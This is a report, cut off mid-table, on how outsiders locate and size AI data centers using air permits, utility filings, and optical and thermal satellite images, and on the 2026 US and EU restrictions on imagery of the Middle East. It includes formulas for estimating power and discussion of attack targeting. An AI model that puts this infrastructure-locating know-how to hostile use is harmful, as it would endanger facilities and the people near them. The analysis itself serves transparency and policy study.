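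xAI couldn't keep the secret through the summer because it needed a lot of electricity. The city's utility, MLGW, published a fact sheet saying that the project would at first use the substation next to it, which had served an Electrolux factory. xAI wanted 150 megawatts in all, according to the fact sheet, and this would need approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW. That gave opponents a public body to write to, and by July 29 the Memphis coalition (2024), a group of environmental and community organizations, had sent the board a letter objecting to the request. The board approved it in November. TVA's chief executive said that TVA had "an obligation to serve" and could set conditions but not refuse, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

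xAI didn't wait for the grid. It brought in gas turbines on trailers, and the data center, later named Colossus 1, started up in September 2024. Residents noticed the turbines first. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the lawyers who later took xAI to court, describes what happened next. On August 1, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

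On April 9, 2025, SELC had the site photographed from an aircraft and counted 35 turbines. The mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. On April 24, SELC commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera and found more than 30 running. SELC opposes the project, but it published the pictures, so anyone could repeat the count.

MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025), issued on May 5, reported that the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, 8 from the old substation and 142 from a new one. xAI had asked for another 150, and a further substation was under construction. RAND's distinction between finding a target and planning an attack applies here. An attacker who already knew the address would learn little from the aerial count, but MLGW's figures showed how much the site depended on one substation. The utility published them to reassure customers that their own supply was safe, which it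 could have done with the totals alone.

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced that month that xAI was removing some of the temporary turbines. According to its announcement, *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, about half of the working ones would stay until the next substation was ready and then become backup. In June, SELC notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. By SELC's account, xAI then removed all the turbines that the pending permit didn't cover. On July 2, the county approved the permit for 15 turbines. SELC appealed, and in December a local board dismissed the appeal as moot. The Shelby County Health Department's undated *Public Notice* reports a request to reduce the number to 12.

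Other records cast doubt on the Greater Memphis Chamber's description of the 15 turbines as a "secondary emergency backup power source". Cleanview concluded from the utility's figures and satellite images that the site gets 300 megawatts from the grid. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power alone at 340 megawatts since November 2025. If both figures are right, the site can't run at full power on the grid alone. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue*, another document from the NAACP's lawyers, states that the permitted turbines and TVA were both powering Colossus 1 by the end of summer 2025.

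Anyone applying the generator method to the permit would also have underestimated the site's IT power. The 15 turbines produce roughly 16 megawatts each, or about 240 in total. Dividing by 1.4 gives about 170 megawatts of IT power, half of Epoch AI's figure.

### The second site, across the state line

In March 2025 the chamber announced a second xAI data center in Memphis, now called Colossus 2, without explaining how the company would power it. In May, SELC (2025) publicized a plan for dozens more turbines there, which it had found through a records request before xAI applied for any permit. In an update the same week, MLGW disclosed that xAI had first asked for 260 megawatts at the site and that the two had since discussed as much as 1.1 gigawatts. The public therefore had a fair idea of the project's scale before xAI made a final request for power.

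xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. An affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant there in July 2025. That month Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit, because they stood on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The company then installed them between August and December, according to the NAACP's complaint. With no permit application to read, the first public sign that they were running was noise, which neighbors began to complain about in November.

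In January 2026, the EPA stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Reporters then flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and found turbines still running without permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. Also in January, xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which the state's permit board approved on March 10, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). The 41 turbines will have a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, according to Scientific American.

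The NAACP's complaint, filed in April, listed at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. By May, Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reported 33 without permits. The lawsuit also made internal documents public. Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from Democratic congressman Frank Pallone, cites them as evidence of the "frantic pace" at which the company started up the turbines.

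On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Eleven days later, after a two-day hearing, the Mississippi Permit Board upheld its permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

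Permits revealed little about either xAI site in the early months, because xAI was running the turbines without them. Most of the information came from neighbors, records requests, the utility and aircraft. Keeping the location secret in June 2024 gave xAI at most a few weeks before residents saw the turbines.

### Searching records across whole states

In Memphis, people started with a site they knew about, but journalists and researchers have also used permits to discover sites across whole states and, in one case, the entire country.

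Business Insider (2026) asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits that cover backup generators at data centers. It used the permits to identify each data center's location and owner and estimate its power use, then published a map. The latest version, from June 2026, covers permits issued through 2025, including at least 20 for power plants meant to serve data centers. The investigation found 176 new data center permits in 34 states in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026).

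Business Insider estimated that if every permitted data center operated, they would use between 224.3 and 358.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of 26 to 41 gigawatts. Most of the range presumably comes from uncertainty about usage, since a generator permit suggests a site's capacity but not how much of it the operator will use. Amazon and QTS, a data center company, both disputed the method. Their objection affects the electricity totals much more than the map, because the mapped locations don't depend on estimates of usage.

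Swire's point about shared learning applies because one newsroom's requests to 51 governments spared everyone else the work. Anyone looking for a generator-backed data center in a given American county can now start from a published map, so an operator that leaves the address off its website hides the site mainly from people who don't look for such a map.

Smaller investigations have examined permits in more detail. OPB's reporter studied permits for 14 Amazon data centers within a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River. Floodlight found that at least 38 data centers in Texas had received minor permits since 2024. In Virginia, Sierra Club added up the permitted emissions of data center generators and got nearly 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about as much as the state's grid power plants actually emitted in 2025. The generator figure is a legal maximum, and generators that run only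 for tests will emit far less, but the count of generators behind it is still useful for measuring the industry. Sierra Club complains in *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* that Virginia approves generators with almost no public notice, so residents may not know that a permit exists until someone compiles the records.

Reporters have also used records in China, a much less open country. In July 2025 Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from western China. It found that authorities in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data centers, many of them in the desert. The operators planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia processors of kinds that the United States bars from sale to China. Unlike American air permits, these filings named the chips, but they did not show whether the operators had managed to buy them.

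### Where the trail runs out

A person searching for a particular data center may find no permit online, even in the United States, because local governments decide what to publish and some put little on the web. Responsibility for permits is also divided between state and local agencies. Four Tennessee counties, including Shelby County, run their own air pollution programs, so someone who asked only the state for generator permits would have missed the turbines in Memphis. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an article on Epoch AI's database of large sites, describes how Epoch's staff get around such gaps. For Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they combined land use maps and turbine permits with satellite and aerial pictures.

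A permit records what a company may build, but the company's plans can change. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original schedule would have expected that capacity too early. A company may also install equipment without a permit. Common Dreams reported that Floodlight used a thermal drone to find 45 gas generators running without permits at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, built by DataOne for Microsoft. After studying Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on permits and company statements alone.

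The most persistent gap in these records is the identity of tenants. The owner of the generators applies for the permit, and nothing requires it to disclose who rents the computers. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 became public in May 2026 because Anthropic announced it. After two years of permits, hearings and aerial photographs, outsiders knew how many turbines the site had and where its water came from, but they could not have learned from the records whose models would run there.

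A colocation landlord's generator permit covers the whole building, so even a nationwide collection of permits wouldn't show where Amazon was renting space.

Outside the United States, disclosure varies widely. Irish planning registers, appeals and environmental licenses are open enough that UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a website that tracks data centers, lists them alongside permits from Virginia and California. EU governments keep individual sites' energy reports confidential. In China, investment approvals can be detailed, but officials who wanted to hide a project could keep its approval off the internet, and an outsider would have no agency they could sue to get it.

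## What satellites reveal

Satellites can photograph a data center even where the authorities publish no permits. Some of the images are free, and commercial companies sell sharper ones, although governments and sellers sometimes restrict access. Most are optical images, which record visible and near-infrared sunlight. Thermal images record the heat that surfaces give off. Researchers use both to locate data centers, estimate their power and check companies' claims. They have had the most success with large sites whose approximate location was already public.

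### Resolution, timing and price

A satellite picture's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency gives away pictures from its Sentinel-2 satellites with a resolution of 10 meters. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. More than 1,000 of those pixels fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel. A large cooling fan, 5.5 meters across, is about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimeter picture, but it fills only about a quarter of one Sentinel-2 pixel and can't be made out.

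Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when crews clear a field, when large buildings appear and when the roofs go on. Janosov used them in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* to measure how much vegetation had disappeared. To identify generators and other equipment, an analyst needs a resolution of 50 centimeters or finer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The small fans on some cooling units are distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

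Sentinel-2 photographs most land about every five days, an interval called its revisit time, but clouds spoil many pictures. Customers who want sharper pictures can search a company's archive or pay the company to take new ones, so the record of a site is often patchy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page about a data center in Inner Mongolia, draws on seven high-resolution pictures, with none from the almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI could tell only that one building there came into full operation between March 5 and May 12, 2026.

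Commercial satellite pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. In practice, a recent, sharp picture of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which investors, states and many individuals can easily afford. Searching a large area costs more. A new picture of all 1,900 or so square kilometers of Madison County, Mississippi, would cost nearly $30,000 even at the lowest price. Researchers therefore search with free pictures and pay for sharp ones once they know where to look. Google Earth also shows fairly sharp pictures for free, but users can't choose when the satellite takes them.

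### How to recognize an AI data center from above

Data centers and warehouses look similar from above because both are large buildings with flat, often white roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by three features that seldom occur together in other buildings: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation.

Part of the cooling system stands outdoors, usually on the roof or along the walls, and appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few that are several meters wide. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its database of large sites, says that equipment this massive is hard to hide and that billions of dollars' worth of hardware would overheat without it.

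Backup generators usually stand in a row beside the building. They look like long, narrow containers, sometimes with exhaust stacks, and unlike cooling units they have no visible fans on top. A substation in the United States is typically a flat gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China, operators often put the substation inside a building, so only the cables coming out identify it.

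None of these features is proof on its own. Hospitals have generators too, and a substation next to a data center may supply other customers. But a large building with trucks and loading docks along its sides and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. Krawec, the imagery analyst who wrote the study for the Federation of American Scientists, warns that designs vary so much between companies and countries that these patterns are only a guide.

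### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other people's databases. Once they have an approximate location, they look for the site in satellite images. If they can't find it, they use AI tools to search for permits and other documents, which often give a more precise address.

They then count and measure the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much computing equipment it can run. By comparing the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI found that a unit's capacity is closely related to features that are visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers. Two formulas turn that capacity into power:

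- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a number slightly above 1 that accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the same ratio of total to IT power as in the generator method.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Working from an image, Epoch AI's model estimates that the towers have a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. The researchers could check this against a permit document, which states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion counts every 3 gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts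 of heat. That gives 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

This confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not exactly how much power the computers can draw. The cooling capacity is between a building's IT power and its total power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the usual figure for a hyperscaler, the Omaha building's IT power could be about 175 to 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power as of September 2026.

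Sometimes a company reveals how many chips a site has, which allows a second estimate:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last number allows for IT equipment outside the AI servers. If a building has 50,000 chips and each accounts for 1.8 kilowatts of its server's power, the servers draw 90 megawatts and the building's IT power is about 103 megawatts. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but it rarely has the figures it needs.

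### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI could compare its model with a known cooling capacity at only two sites, including Omaha, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect at both. At other sites, it used less direct figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of those figures. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

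Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 200 megawatts, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 140 and 280 megawatts.

Epoch AI has six sources on the total power of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Some are direct reports of the site's capacity, and others are Epoch AI's own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The results range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy. Across eight buildings, the gap between 147 and 190 adds up to 344 megawatts, slightly more than the IT power of xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center. The agreement is still reassuring, although the six sources may not be independent.

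Misidentifying the equipment can also cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which can remove far more heat per fan because they evaporate water. This led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed an error that only doubled the estimate.

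Even an error of 40% matters little for security, because someone choosing a target needs to know only that the site is large, which is obvious from the satellite image without any formula.

### Checking announcements in Ajman and Memphis

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman. The site would have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Krawec compared the company's announcements with satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025.

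A free Sentinel-2 picture from the day before the announcement confirms that Khazna had broken ground. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, which a sharper picture from a month later shows was the start of a paved road. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the data center's "steel structures" were complete. But the foundations were unfinished in a picture from April 3, crews were still laying them in pictures from May and June, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures rule out a complete frame in April. The April announcement also gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, over a year after the original opening date. Krawec found the new date much more realistic.

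The company had an incentive to sound optimistic, and outsiders could not correct it from press releases alone. In January 2026, satellite images provided a similar check on Musk's claims about xAI's Colossus 2 data center. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

Pictures can also fill gaps in official figures. At Colossus 1, Krawec saw a substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one Memphis's utility had described, and inferred that it would supply roughly the same amount of power. That estimate matches the additional power xAI had requested.

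### Huawei's campus in Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. A visitor would have trouble telling which contain AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used satellite images to tell them apart. The northern group has far fewer cooling towers than the southern and western groups. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, and need more cooling as a result, so the northern buildings probably hold few powerful AI chips. Of the remaining buildings, four looked complete, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

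The researchers then looked for signs that these buildings were running. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges, or "ghosts", in the picture. They saw ghosts at several cooling towers and, in one picture, what appeared to be water vapor above a tower. Cars in front of a building are weaker evidence, because they may belong to construction workers. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* relies on ghosts and parked cars to judge that two of Meta's buildings are operating. By August 2026, three of the four buildings in Horinger had shown signs of operation. A local government announcement implied that the fourth was complete by late September, and Epoch AI expected it to start in December.

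The researchers had to rely mostly on documents to convert 286 megawatts into an estimate of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, racks in the area are reportedly about 76% occupied, which reduces the total for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three that are running. The researchers estimated that those three hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, based on estimates of Huawei's chip sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use.

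Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings have 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the world's largest data center by computing capacity, has about 14 times the 81,000 estimate. Even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

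The study also shows that a remote location gives a large campus little protection. Epoch AI searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of which also belongs to Huawei.

### What thermal imagery adds

An optical picture can show that a building has all its cooling equipment, but it may not show whether any of it is running. Thermal pictures help because working chillers and transformers are warmer than idle ones. SatVu (2025), a London company that sells thermal satellite pictures, published a 3.5-meter-resolution picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says it shows which parts of the site were active.

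SatVu said its picture showed one of the largest mines but didn't name it. A news report, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, noted that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale and described that mine as the largest in the country. Withholding the name therefore did little to hide whose site it was.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that heat can reveal a data center's startup days or weeks before its owner announces it. One picture covers 16 square kilometers, more than four times the area of the Abilene campus. SatVu also promises monitoring in near real time, but the Texas picture is poor evidence for that because it came from the HotSat-1 satellite, whose camera has since failed, according to Payload, a space industry publication. SatVu didn't launch HotSat-2 until March 30, 2026.

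SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where a 50-megawatt building had a reported startup date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but all of them were cold, and SynMax, which sells monitoring services, concluded that the building wasn't running yet. An analyst with only an optical image could easily have counted those 50 megawatts as operational.

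Thermal pictures can't replace optical ones. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, a large cooling fan is less than two pixels wide, so an analyst can't count the fans on each unit. An analyst also can't tell from a single picture whether a data center has never run or its operator has shut it down for a day. Repeated pictures would help, and over long periods they can also show local warming. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images show a heat island, an area warmer than its surroundings, around a data center in Pando, Uruguay.

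Thermal imagery harms operators mainly commercially, because rivals and investors can learn early when a new building starts operating. A hostile state could use the same images to avoid wasting an attack on an empty building.

### Chips, owners and users

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing capacity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from a picture how many chips a data center has, what kind they are and how much power it is using. Krawec accepts that satellites can't see the chips, but replies that pictures are still valuable for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity.

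A site's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of IT power, and the two Meta buildings in Eagle Mountain at 151,000 from 133 megawatts. By these figures, the Meta buildings get more than twice as much computing capacity from each megawatt. A researcher who measured a site's power accurately but assumed the wrong chips could still misjudge its capacity by that factor.

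Epoch AI normally infers the type of chip from the owner's purchases and when the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operational by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This works only if someone has already identified the owner, and a satellite image of an unmarked building's roof doesn't show who that is. Satellite images are even less help in finding out which AI company rents the computers.

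Even power is hard to estimate for Amazon's standard data center, because it has no obvious cooling fans outside and Epoch AI can't apply its cooling model. Yet one such building can contain tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical as operators put more power into the same space. For now, an analyst who relied only on fans would miss some very large data centers.

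Satellite images taken during construction sometimes reveal more than later ones. Krawec suggests that before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see from the foundations how the rows of racks will be arranged, and estimate how many there will be. Operators have good reason to keep that layout secret, but they can hardly hide it until the roof is on.

### Finding a site that nobody has named

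Krawec thinks optical satellite images are better for tracking known data centers than for finding new ones. Many of the buildings look too generic to recognize without other information, and recent images are harder to get than old ones. The first image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, supports this view. It predates any announcement by Khazna and shows two fenced construction yards that could have belonged to almost any project.

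Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi using free satellite images. A New York Times report had placed them in Madison County, so the researchers looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on buildings that could be data centers. They confirmed the find by matching the buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

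The researchers already knew the county from the newspaper, so their search doesn't contradict Krawec's doubts about searching a whole country, but it does show how little a searcher needs to know beforehand. A company that discloses only the general area of a campus is relying on many similar buildings nearby to hide it. That is reasonable in northern Virginia, but not in a rural county with one huge construction site. It also helped the researchers that Amazon repeats a design, because anyone who has identified one of its standard buildings can recognize the next, even though the buildings may be hard to measure.

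Researchers also find sites while looking for others. Epoch AI was searching for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, when it found new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Companies often build near one another because they need the same kind of land and grid connections, so a known campus is a good place to start looking for more.

Software could extend the search to much larger areas. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published an image classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution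 that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis.

A search program must recognize data centers and also reject nearly everything else. If it examined a million large buildings and mistook 1 in 1,000 for a data center, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had only between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Someone would have to check each alarm against sharper pictures or documents, which is feasible for a government or a research group but not for most people looking for one company's building.

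Smaller data centers are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. An array of cooling towers looks out of place on a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At about 1 megawatt, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt data center fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the operator doesn't try to hide the site.

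Satellite images can't reveal that Amazon is renting space in a building, even a large one, because a perfect image would show the landlord's chillers but nothing that identifies the tenant.

Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of how much researchers can find by combining images with other sources. When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 16, 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity. On December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to calculate the world total from estimated chip sales, which makes that total uncertain.

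Some of the missing capacity is probably easy to find, because the database leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and the researchers work on the largest sites first. But Epoch AI expects some sites to be so obscure that no news story, rumor or existing database mentions them. It sees a particular gap below 100 megawatts, where many smaller data centers could add up to a significant share of the world's AI computing capacity.

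## Whether exposed sites can be hidden again

A company can't move a campus after someone has published its location, so hiding the site again means withdrawing the information. Satellite companies, map services and government record offices may hold copies, and so may anyone who has downloaded a picture or a permit. During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States asked satellite companies to withhold pictures of a region that contains several large data centers. This hid many recent events for months, but it did little to hide buildings that satellites had photographed before the war.

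### How Planet and Vantor restricted their pictures

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Its customers normally get the pictures within hours. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, news outlets used commercial satellite pictures, many of them Planet's, to report damage to American bases and a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Planet then cut off access in three steps:

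- **March 6:** Planet began holding back new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours.
- **March 9 to 11 (reports differ on the day):** It lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases.
- **April 4:** It announced that it would withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. It would release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest.

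The April announcement applied to pictures that some customers had probably already seen. If Planet had kept to its 14-day schedule, it had released everything up to about March 21, so it had to withdraw nearly two weeks of pictures to go back to March 9. On March 6, a researcher had found that pictures of the Iranian coast viewed a day earlier were gone, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which cites The Economist. A company can remove pictures from its own catalog, but it can't easily retrieve the copies that customers have saved.

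Vantor, formerly Maxar, is the other major American supplier. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls to parts of the Middle East (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor can limit who may order new pictures or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are targeting. The limit on existing pictures matters most for a data center because it could stop new customers from buying prewar pictures, whereas Planet's measures went back only to March.

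### A request in place of an order

Planet told its customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". The government can also order companies to withhold images for national security reasons, under a license condition known as shutter control. Since 1992, every American company that operates commercial imaging satellites has needed a license from NOAA, the federal weather and oceans agency. A shutter control order largely avoids a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power.

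A 2020 revision of the rules requires any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". If officials make a voluntary request instead, they don't have to justify the area or set an end date, and there is no order for anyone to challenge in court. Companies also have strong reasons to agree. The US government is their main customer, and suppliers adopt their own restrictions to avoid sanctions under their licenses, according to AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026).

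Earlier American restrictions on satellite images worked only while few other companies could take the same pictures. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, a US agency bought exclusive rights to all pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite able to photograph it in high resolution. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment limited the sharpness of American companies' pictures of Israel for many years. The limit was originally 2 meters, but NOAA later relaxed it to 0.4 meters because a dozen foreign companies were already selling sharper pictures than the old rule allowed, according to KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout*.

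### What other countries' satellites still showed

Foreign satellites continued to photograph the Gulf in 2026. Journalists bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and from resellers of European, South American and Asian imagery. They also used free images from Copernicus, the EU program that includes the Sentinel-2 satellites. European companies filled part of the gap in American imagery but lacked some of the larger American operators' near-real-time capabilities, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026).

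According to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, The Washington Post used images that Iran had released to show its successful strikes. Its reporters worked out the locations shown in 128 of them and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images. They counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. They also used older Planet images for comparison and found ten damaged structures in them that Iran's images didn't show.

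CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's pictures. Iran had its own sources, including a satellite it acquired from a Chinese company in 2024. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite pictures. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide the pictures American companies withhold, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

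The restrictions therefore probably hurt Iran less than they hurt Planet's ordinary customers, who include news organizations, researchers, insurers and commodity traders. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who uses public sources, said the restrictions did the most harm in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments' accounts are still in dispute. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, thought the policy would affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield, as Gohd (2026) reported in *'It probably will start a precedent'*.

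Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the case for a short delay but doubted the need for an indefinite one. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," Lair told CJR. That is true of a ship or a mobile missile launcher, which will probably have moved by then.

### Europe's delays, and whether the limits still hold

On May 26, the United States also asked the EU to delay its free images from Sentinel-1, which uses radar, and Sentinel-2 by 24 hours. The EU's governments agreed on July 13 to a delay for an area in the Sea of Oman, but did not publish the area's exact boundary. EU rules allow such restrictions for security but require them to interrupt access as little as possible, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it void without explaining why.

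The delays continued anyway. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found an unannounced 24-hour delay that had begun in March, four months before the decision on the Sea of Oman. A week later, an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm the areas covered, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Bellingcat, the investigative group that published the finding, lists the affected zones as the eastern Mediterranean with the Israeli coast, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman.

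Reports conflict on the American limits on satellite imagery. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), a trade press article from July 5, reported that Planet had restored its archive of the region. But the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on July 7, so any reopening may have been brief. On October 6 the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp pictures had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. In November, however, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a New York Times video report that described restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed.

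These accounts are compatible if the zones shrank in the autumn but remained large. NEWSru.co.il, again citing the New York Times, reported on December 2 that companies were still restricting pictures of the Middle East. Planet does release some, including a September 18 picture of a Saudi airport that Reuters distributed. The limits may become more formal, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite companies that hold government contracts.

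### Why withholding new pictures doesn't hide a building

A data center stays where it is, so an attacker who wants to find one can use a picture from last year. Even a permanent ban on new pictures would hide only what has changed since the last available one. The effect depends on how quickly the thing in the picture changes:

| What someone wants to learn | Effect of a 14-day delay | Effect of indefinite withholding |
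|---|---|---|
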